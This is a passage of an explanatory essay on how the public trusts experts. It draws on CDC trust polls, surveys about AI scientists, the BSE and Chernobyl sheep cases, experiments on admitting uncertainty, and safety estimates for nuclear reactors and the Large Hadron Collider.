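| Democrats, in the CDC | 92% | 34% | −58 |
| Independents, in the CDC | 77% | 47% | −30 |
| Republicans, in the CDC | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| All adults, in their state health department | 80% | 66% | −14 |
| All adults, in their local health department | 82% | 70% | −12 |

In Pew's survey, taken halfway between the two polls, 90% of Democrats were still confident in scientists. If that was also true in spring 2026, at least 56% of Democrats were confident in scientists but did not trust the CDC's recommendations.

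People also distinguish between an agency's scientists and its leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre in Philadelphia, surveyed 1,650 adults in February 2026. SSRS reports that respondents were significantly more confident in career scientists at the CDC and two other health agencies than in the agencies' leaders to give the public trustworthy information. On specific topics, they also had more confidence in major professional associations than in federal agencies.

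It can be reasonable to trust an agency's scientists and doubt its recommendations. The adviser in the earlier factory example called 95% of safe factories safe and 10% of unsafe ones, which gave her assurances a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Suppose a new boss ignores her judgment half the time and just says "safe". The office now calls 97.5% of safe factories safe, but also 55% of unsafe ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. The adviser is as accurate as before, but the resident can't tell which assurances come from her and has to discount all of them.

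A Democrat might think the CDC's new leaders overrule the evidence, while a Republican might think the old leaders did. The polls don't show who is right, because they measure trust and not whether the recommendations deserve it. A non-specialist could judge that by comparing the recommendations with those of medical associations and of health agencies abroad.

The polls also leave the cause of the fall uncertain. People may trust an agency more when their own party runs it, which would explain why Democrats' trust went from 29 points above Republicans' to 33 points below. But if party loyalty were the whole explanation, Republicans' trust should have risen steeply, and independents' trust should not have fallen by 30 points. Republicans' trust rose by only four points, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

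The new leaders' actions are probably a large part of the explanation. HealthDay reports that 68% of respondents worried that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and 60% worried that officials made too many decisions without following standard processes. These doubts are more about integrity than skill. But they are weak evidence of what changed people's minds, because someone who distrusts an agency for any reason is likely to agree with most criticisms of it.

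State and local health departments offer a rough comparison, since Kennedy does not run them. Trust fell by 14 points for state departments and 12 for local ones, compared with 27 for the CDC. If the smaller declines reflect a general loss of faith in public health, only about 13 to 15 points of the CDC's decline are specific to it. But events at the CDC may also have reduced trust in state and local departments, in which case subtracting their declines would understate the effect of the change in leadership. Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment in which everyone sees the same recommendation, but a randomly chosen half are told it came from career scientists and the other half that it came from the agency's leaders.

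### What Americans think of AI scientists

Annenberg's surveys have also covered artificial intelligence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of scientists in general and of climate scientists. Respondents rated each field from 1 to 5 on 13 items. The table gives some of the averages from February 2025, when 1,716 people took part. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people worry about them.

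| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Fraud prevented | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

People rated AI scientists higher on competence than on trustworthiness, as they did scientists in general, but the gap was about twice as large (0.68 points compared with 0.35). They thought AI scientists were almost as likely as other scientists to catch mistakes and prevent fraud. This similarity may not mean much, because the scores are close to the midpoint, which people who don't know are likely to choose. Some respondents may also have been thinking of university researchers and others of the people who run AI companies, and trust in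 those companies is a separate question.

Opinion on AI scientists was much less political. On the combined scale, liberals scored them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. Ideology also did not predict whether people supported federal funding for AI research. The best predictor was whether they thought the research was beneficial.

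Walter and colleagues also checked whether people were becoming more comfortable with AI scientists as AI became more familiar. The overall rating did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, although more Americans had started using AI. One year is too short to rule out a slow improvement. But trust can also change suddenly, as when Democrats' trust in the CDC fell by 58 points in about a year. The small gap between liberals and conservatives in early 2025 may not last if politicians take opposite sides on AI.

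## How false reassurance and admitted uncertainty affect trust

Trust can also fall when a reassurance turns out to be false. For years British ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new and fatal brain disease, most likely caught from cattle.

### British beef

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in November 1986. It spread through feed containing the ground-up remains of other cattle. In February 1989 a committee under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. The committee reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for about two centuries without apparent harm, and BSE looked like scrapie that had crossed into cattle. But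 the committee added that if it was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a cat in Bristol, the first case recorded in cats. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said beef was safe for everyone, including children and hospital patients.

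By 1990 nobody was known to have caught BSE, but this was very weak evidence that nobody would. Diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to produce symptoms, so doctors would have expected to see few cases or none by then even if beef had been dangerous. The argument from scrapie was better evidence, but it depended on BSE being scrapie, which nobody had shown.

Lord Phillips, a judge, led the public inquiry into BSE and reported in October 2000. He found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were so worried about causing a panic that they set out to reassure the public. They cited the Southwood report as if it had scientifically established that belief, when it had given a provisional opinion. Phillips also concluded that BSE probably came from a new source in the 1970s rather than from scrapie.

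The Independent reported that he criticised a cover-up during the first six months after the discovery. After that, he said, there was "no concealment of information", but there was "a failure to give the public a balanced picture about risk". Officials kept saying that beef was safe without always explaining that this was because slaughterhouses had to remove the parts of the animal most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord. Someone who heard that explanation would have known to ask whether the slaughterhouses were doing it. In 1995 government inspectors made unannounced visits and found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

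The public could not make such visits, but they could notice that BSE seemed to have reached cats, and that in November 1989 the government had banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food while saying there was nothing to worry about. Neither fact showed that beef was dangerous. The ban could have been a sensible precaution against a small risk, and the apparent spread to cats made that risk somewhat larger. But both were reasons to doubt anyone who sounded certain. The question was settled later, when young people began to die of variant CJD, the human form of the disease, starting with 19-year-old Stephen Churchill in May 1995. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

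Phillips thought the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, because people felt betrayed when they learned the truth and stopped believing what the government said about other risks. In Baier's terms, they had trusted the government rather than merely relied on its forecasts, and they could reasonably feel wronged because officials had known about the uncertainty and chosen not to dwell on it.

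### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In Cumbria, north-west England, scientists made a similar mistake about sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers there at length for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their land. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, and scientists predicted that caesium levels in the animals would be safe in about three weeks. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. It covered more than four thousand British farms at the time, and the last controls ended only in 2012.

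The scientists had used a model based on alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so plants can't take it up, and lambs are contaminated only by what first lands on the grass. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up into new grass, lambs ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. As with BSE, specialists had applied a conclusion from a case that looked similar without checking whether it was similar in the ways that mattered.

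The farmers could not have corrected the chemistry, but they were the specialists on sheep and grazing, and the scientists ignored them there too. Officials advised them to keep the lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. There was so little of this grass that, according to one farmer, the flocks would have reduced it to a desert within days. Another official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers had never known a sheep to eat. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition if fenced in, ruining the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

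Following the scientists' advice could also be expensive. Farmers were allowed to sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed, so scientists told farmers to wait for the caesium levels to drop. Some who waited lost their right to compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Meanwhile, lowland farmers bought marked sheep cheaply, kept them until the caesium had gone, and sold them at a good profit.

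The farmers saw more of the science than the public usually does. The forecast gave a date, so they could check whether it was right. They watched scientists choose where to take samples and get different readings a short distance apart. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test. The man holding the counter tested those sheep again, and only three failed. Retesting only the sheep that failed makes a flock look less contaminated. If the counter is noisy, a sheep whose true level is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing a single test, but a 75% chance of passing at least one of two.

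Many farmers also doubted that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The area that stayed restricted was a crescent close to Sellafield, the nuclear site where a reactor, then known as Windscale, had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes could identify the source. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134. Material from Sellafield was older, and because caesium-134 decays much faster, its ratio was about ten to one. Scientists told public meetings that the samples matched Chernobyl and that Sellafield was not the source.

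This kind of fingerprint can show that Chernobyl fallout is present without ruling out other sources. Suppose half the caesium-137 in a sample came from Chernobyl and half from Sellafield. For every 100 parts of caesium-137, the sample would contain 30 parts of caesium-134, with 25 from Chernobyl and 5 from Sellafield. The resulting ratio of 3.3 to one is much closer to Chernobyl's than to Sellafield's. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

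The farmers were therefore partly right, though some of their evidence was poor. High, wet, peaty fells would hold a lot of caesium from any source, so the crescent on the map was weak evidence of contamination from Sellafield. Their better evidence was the ministry's response when they asked for pre-Chernobyl measurements from the fell tops. It sent them figures from after the accident, and then older figures from the coastal lowlands. Without earlier measurements from the fells, nobody could say with confidence how much caesium had been there before the accident.

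When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the 1957 fire. The secrecy around the fire was their reason for not believing the authorities now, though Wynne at first thought they had not answered his question. In Goldman's terms, they were judging the authorities by their track record. A failed forecast about soil is not strong evidence against a measurement of isotopes, which depends on different science, but the same officials had announced both with the same certainty. Listeners cannot use a speaker's confidence to judge a claim if the speaker sounds equally sure when right and when wrong.

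Wynne listed criteria by which he thought laypeople judge science. Some resemble Goldman's and Anderson's, such as whether predictions come true, whether the experts have suspect affiliations and whether they accept criticism. Others are new, as the farmers also asked whether scientists used knowledge that other people already had and whether the form of a claim fitted what they knew of the world. A single figure for a whole valley seemed wrong to farmers who knew that neighbouring farms, or even two parts of one farm, could differ.

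Wynne also argued that trust is not the most basic explanation. In his view, the farmers' trust depended on their social identity, and they turned against scientists who treated their craft as worthless. This is plausible, but his interviews cannot separate it from the simpler explanation that the scientists had been wrong about things the farmers could check. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that seemed to take his study as its model, found it "hardly surprising" that local people were suspicious of experts. Wynne conceded that some of the farmers probably expected too much of science in an emergency. The farmers also held two theories that conflict if taken literally: that the scientists had known all along that the contamination would last, and that they were too arrogant to admit they didn't know.

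His point about identity better explains why trust can seem to fall suddenly. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they kept their suspicions from journalists. A survey before Chernobyl might have recorded them as content or as having no opinion, so their later hostility would have looked like a sudden change. Some apparently sudden falls in trust may reflect old doubts that people have only now found a reason to voice.

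### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

During the summer of 1986, the farmers lost whatever trust they had in official scientists. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that trust is usually much easier to destroy than to create. He thought conflicts over technology were a side effect of an open democracy in which technological and social changes steadily wear trust away, not a result of public ignorance.

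Slovic's evidence came from about a hundred students, who read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad news had much larger effects than the good news. He gave four reasons. Bad events are usually definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good management mostly consists of nothing going wrong. People give bad events more weight, and they find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust also perpetuates itself, because people avoid those they distrust and interpret their actions in the worst light.

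Later researchers called the effect a "negativity bias", according to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), but people can show the same pattern without any bias. Suppose a well-run plant has no serious safety failure in 99% of years, and a badly run plant has none in 80%. A clean year is only 1.24 times as likely at the well-run plant, so it is weak evidence of good management. A failure is 20 times as likely at the badly run plant. A sensible neighbour would therefore need about 14 clean years to make up for one failure.

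The same reasoning suggests that good news should build trust quickly if a bad manager would be unlikely to produce it. Among Slovic's items, the event that raised students' trust most was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down. Managers with something to hide would be reluctant to agree to such a board.

Tests on other topics have mostly found the asymmetry, but with limits. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones, but how people interpreted an event also depended on what they already thought of the technology. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's judgments reflected both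 the type of news and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. People may explain away a single report that conflicts with their existing trust or distrust of an industry.

Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) criticized Slovic's list because its bad items tended to be specific events, while many of its good ones were general policies. When they separated the two, the asymmetry was weaker for policies. It was also weaker for the pharmaceutical industry than for nuclear power. All these studies found that a bad event affects people's trust more than a good one. But because they asked people how they would react to a piece of news, they don't show how long real trust takes to recover.

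### What it costs to admit doubt

Gummer and Acheson might have feared that admitting doubt about beef would destroy trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature. Some participants read only an estimate. Others read it with either a range of plausible values or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. In the last experiment, the BBC varied a live news story about British employment figures in the same way.

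People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or a verbal warning. A range reduced their trust in the figure only slightly and had little or no effect on their trust in its source. The verbal warning reduced trust more. This makes sense because a range also shows how small the uncertainty is. Readers who are told that unemployment is 3.9%, give or take 0.2 points, know that it is not 6%, but if they are told only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower", they have to guess by how much.

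Admitting that specialists disagree is riskier than giving an error range or a probability. In a 2020 review of 48 experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reports of conflict among scientists had negative effects more often than other kinds of uncertainty did. People can treat a range as part of the finding, but they have to decide whom to believe when scientists disagree.

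To test what happens when a confident claim fails, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government representative's announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. A randomly chosen half read a version that expressed certainty, and the rest read one that mentioned uncertainties. Everyone then read conflicting information about the vaccines' effectiveness. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version, by 0.34 standard deviations (enough to move someone from 50th to about 63rd place in a line of 100). Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further.

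A larger fall in trust doesn't always mean a worse result. If a confident announcement raises trust at first, trust could fall further and still end at the same level as in the other group. People in a ten-minute online study also have no history with the speaker, while a real government will make many more announcements. Still, Charlotte Dries and colleagues (2024) also concluded in *When evidence changes* that stating uncertainty at the start protects trust when the evidence later shifts.

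Whether an agency gains trust by sounding certain depends on how likely its claim is to fail. Suppose that, compared with a cautious announcement, a confident one raises trust by two points if the claim holds up and lowers it by 18 if it doesn't. The confident announcement is then better for trust on average only if the chance of failure is below 10%. Officials in 1990 could not have reliably estimated the chance that BSE would infect people, so they had no good grounds for thinking that sounding certain would gain them trust on average.

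Openness about drawbacks can also work against an agency's main goal, even when it increases trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in the United States and Denmark with over 13,000 people, who read about a new COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

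John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out benefits, harms and uncertainties. For vaccines, British participants found both equally trustworthy on average. For nuclear power, they found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more afterwards. People who began with neutral or negative views trusted the balanced message more on both subjects. These are usually the people a campaign most needs to reach, but a government that wants support for a nuclear power station quickly might still choose the persuasive message.

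### Telling people about failed replications

Scientists also have to choose between reassuring the public and admitting uncertainty about their own fields. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported that they had repeated 100 published studies and judged that only 39 of the repeats had reproduced the original result. Some of them worried that discussing this in public would damage trust in psychology.

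Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens (2018) divided 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, into four groups. One group read about failed replications in psychology. A second also read about the questionable research practices that may have caused them, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. A third read about both and about reforms that would prevent such failures. The fourth was a control group. All three informed groups, including the one told about reforms, trusted past psychological research less than the control group did. Only the group told about reforms also trusted future research significantly less than the control group, although the three informed groups did not differ significantly from one another on this.

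Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted psychology less when they learned that few of its results replicate. The researchers tried to restore trust by telling participants that the field had become more transparent, explaining the failures, or saying that later studies were replicating well. None of these had a clear effect, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

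The third result is the most worrying, because better replication is a good reason to trust a field more. Together with Slovic's findings, it suggests that a field may have to do good work for years before outsiders notice. The initial fall in trust is less of a problem, because trust should depend on the evidence. Someone who had assumed that 90% of published findings would hold up should trust them less after learning that the figure is nearer 40%.

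Admitting a fault goes against a researcher's own interest, so it can make people trust the researcher more even if it lowers their confidence in the work. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that people considered researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own field's practices and said they intended to change. Cumbrian farmers seem to have felt the same way. One of their union representatives told Wynne that there might be hope for the future when a scientist says he doesn't know.

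### The dispute over transparency

Phillips concluded that trust requires openness, and that openness requires officials to admit uncertainty. The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether trust requires openness in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her lectures for the BBC. She observed that public bodies were publishing more than ever, yet people did not seem to trust them more. She thought the main threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. Publishing everything does little to stop deception, since it can leave people with a mass of information they have no means of judging. It can also make things worse, because officials who know that every note will become public may leave out anything of substance.

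On O'Neill's view, a misleading message is worse than silence and people needed a claim they could assess, so her argument does not excuse the campaign about beef. The campaign could have stated the condition about slaughterhouses in one sentence.

The philosopher Stephen John (2018) raises a different objection, that many people have a false picture of how good science works. They imagine researchers as detached and always in agreement about method. If they see scientists arguing, making judgment calls and being rude about their critics, they may mistake normal science for bad science. His example is the 2009 release of more than a thousand emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one, Phil Jones, the head of the research unit, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

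The decline was in some tree-ring records, which researchers use to estimate past temperatures. After about 1960, these records stop matching thermometers and wrongly suggest cooling. Jones had replaced that part of the tree-ring data with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a report. Specialists would know about the problem because researchers had discussed it in journals, but most people who read the email didn't, and many took it as proof of fraud.

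An independent review in 2010 found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty. But it called the graph misleading, because nothing on it explained what Jones had done, and it criticised the unit for repeatedly failing to be open. The case therefore only partly supports John's argument. Readers did misjudge ordinary talk among colleagues, but a short note under the graph would have made the worst email much less damaging.

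Byron Hyde (2025) argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. He concludes that an institution that cares only about being trusted would do best to lie about its failures, though he does not recommend this. Like John, he thinks the problem comes from an idealised picture of science, and he wants schools and communicators to correct it so that people are less shocked by ordinary error.

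C. Thi Nguyen, who wrote about cognitive islands, argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that experts who must justify each decision to non-specialists are under pressure to use only reasons that non-specialists can follow. They may deceive the public by inventing such reasons while deciding on other grounds. Or they may stop using the judgment they can't explain, and the public then loses expertise it was relying on. Porter's army engineers, with their increasingly formal rules, are a possible example. Nguyen accepts that openness also exposes bias and corruption, and he thinks institutions have to trade one danger against the other.

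The usual reply is that hiding doubt does more damage to trust once people discover it. The beef campaign and the Cumbrian forecasts both support this, but they became famous because the reassurance failed. Confident statements that happened to be right are mostly forgotten, so the famous cases can't show how often concealment backfires. The experiments by Batteux and Petersen are better evidence because they compared people randomly assigned different messages. They suggest that certainty does more harm than caution if it is later contradicted, and that vague reassurance can lower trust even before anything goes wrong.

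The reply is most convincing when the doubt is about the conclusion itself. If scientists don't know whether a disease can infect people, events may well expose that uncertainty, and people need to know about it beforehand. The reply is a weaker argument for publishing every draft and email, which is mostly what John and Nguyen object to. An agency can state how sure it is and what its claim depends on while letting its scientists argue in private.

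The reply also leaves out people harmed by concealment that nobody discovers. Phillips found that the government had not told the people who carried out and enforced the slaughterhouse rules that BSE might endanger humans. They therefore had less reason to make sure every piece of spinal cord was removed, and this lack of warning would have been just as dangerous if the public had never found out about it.

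## Safety claims about disasters too rare to observe

In 1990 the absence of human BSE cases was weak evidence that beef was safe, because the disease takes years to appear. A clean record can also be weak evidence when the accident is rare. A reactor that melts down once in 1,000 years on average has a 97% chance of going 30 years without a meltdown, so 30 years without one is weak evidence for a claim that the true rate is once in 100,000 years.

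### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a machine fails with probability p each time it runs, and that one failure makes another no more or less likely. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of one kind without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

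By the same rule, reactors would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to confirm that they have fewer than one accident in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That would take 100 reactors 300 years. Long before then, engineers would have replaced most of them with new designs, and the old record would be weaker evidence about the new designs' safety.

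The limit of 3/n is a pessimistic bound rather than a best guess, since a machine that has never failed may be far safer than that. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits gives an even more pessimistic result. If two backup systems each pass 100 tests, the limit for each is 3%, and multiplying them gives 0.09% for both failing together. But if each really failed 3% of the time, the chance of 200 passes in a row would be about 0.25%, well below the 5% used to set each limit.

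Non-specialists can do this calculation if they know the number of trials, n. If the claimed risk is far below 3/n, the track record alone can't establish it, so most of the support must come from a model.

### How fault trees produce a probability

Engineers usually build such a model by breaking the disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, illustrates the method with a parachute jump. An event tree starts with the jump and branches on whether the main chute opens and, if it doesn't, whether the reserve does. The jumper dies only if both fail.

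A fault tree works backwards from one of these failures to its causes. The reserve fails if it tangles or never deploys. For it never to deploy, the ripcord must break and the automatic release must fail too. The release fails if its altimeter malfunctions or its battery is dead. Analysts add the probabilities of two rare failures when either one is enough, and multiply them when both have to happen.

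For example, suppose the altimeter and the battery each fail once in 200 jumps, so the automatic release fails about once in 100. If the ripcord breaks once in 1,000 jumps, both ways of opening the reserve fail together once in 100,000. Suppose the reserve also tangles once in 1,000 jumps, so it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 jumps overall. If the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, both chutes fail about once in a million. Confirming this figure directly would take three million jumps without a death, but a few thousand tests of each part would be enough to check the failure rates used to calculate it.

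The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one in 100 of the main chute's failures is due to a packing mistake that the same packer also made on the reserve. This adds a risk of one in 100,000, so the jumper is about eleven times as likely to die as the tree implied. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and leaving it out can make the overall estimate badly wrong even when the failure rate for each part is correct.

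Reactor makers had already produced very small probabilities in this way. General Electric put the chance of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission, called this "nonsense". Other experts put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

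### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year. For a 1965 update that it did not publish, it obtained two calculations of the probability of a major accident. One allowed for as many as one accident in 500 years, while the other put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion.

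In 1972 the agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to improve on the earlier study. Wellock, the historian of the agency's successor, shows that the agency's leaders also wanted to reassure the public. One hoped the new study would "bury" the old one. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took three years and cost about four million dollars.

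The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, far higher than the one in a million that the commission's predecessor had expected. American reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which could show only that the rate was below about one in 67. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, so the support for it had to come from the study's model.

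The executive summary emphasised that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and that a meteor would kill that many in an American population centre about as often. It put the average person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident.

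These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which could total thousands. The summary stated that its nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, whereas the figures for car deaths come from a count.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

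After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the commission asked seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but found that the study had often applied it badly. They couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the stated range of error was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

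One reason was that the errors went in both directions. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several cooling systems at once, but the operators improvised and prevented a meltdown. The Rasmussen team had treated such common-cause failures poorly, which probably made its estimate too low. It had also not accounted for operators' ability to improvise, which made the estimate too high.

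Lewis and colleagues also found that outside experts had struggled to check the calculations because they were so hard to follow. Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. The summary, the part most policymakers read, did not convey how uncertain the numbers were.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that they were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The institute had an interest in that answer, although one of the Lewis reviewers also worked there. Another Lewis reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience (3/n).

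On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission also said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the method where there were enough data. Some press coverage was less careful, including Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). When someone wrote to the commission about the study's methods, it replied that it had not withdrawn its support for the study.

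Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had planned for, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was not acting on this finding. The study was therefore a good guide to how a meltdown could happen, although its estimate of the frequency was unreliable.

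The accident was also evidence about the estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one meltdown would have been 2.5% at that rate and 39% at a rate of one per 1,000. The accident was therefore about 16 times more probable at the higher rate.

Five large power reactors, including Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, have had severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate five times the study's estimate and at the edge of its stated range. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American reactors and a single tsunami led to three of the five meltdowns. The evidence also took more than 30 years to accumulate.

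### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

Nobody would be left to correct a risk estimate after an accident that destroyed the Earth. The Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started in 2008, some critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

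Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered that such collisions already happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and some of the collisions are more energetic than the collider's. The group estimated that the Earth had already been through about 100,000 times as many such collisions as the collider would produce in its working life. By the 3/n rule, this record alone would limit the risk only to three in 100,000, which is not very reassuring when the whole planet is at stake. But cosmic rays also hit the Sun, the other stars and the planets, so the full record is vastly larger.

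However, cosmic rays differ from the collider in one important way. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one from the collider could be slow enough to stay. The scientists who advised Cumbrian farmers had made a mistake of this kind when they applied results from clay soils to peat. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with the difference in three steps:

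1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
3. If it was both stable and uncharged, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or quickly destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers see such stars that have survived for far too long for this to be true.

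A non-specialist can follow this outline but can't check how fast a black hole would grow inside a star. Few physicists could check that either, and many of those who could had ties to CERN. Four of the safety report's five authors, including Mangano, worked at CERN, although Giddings, his partner in the black-hole analysis, worked at the University of California. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN presented the panel that studied the collider's safety in 2003 as independent, but never described this report's authors that way. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's council reviewed and endorsed the report.

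CERN's reasons had also changed. Its 2003 safety report had relied on black holes evaporating, which nobody has observed, and the physicist William Unruh had since raised doubts about the theory behind evaporation. By Anderson's test, responding to these doubts with a better argument counts in CERN's favour. But according to *The Black Hole Case*, its scientists never formally replied to the papers of Otto Rössler, a German chemist whose warnings two major journals had rejected.

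### How courts and the public responded

Several opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court, but no judge decided whether the physics was right. In September 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a case brought by Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho because the American share of the project was too small to give the court jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the collider.

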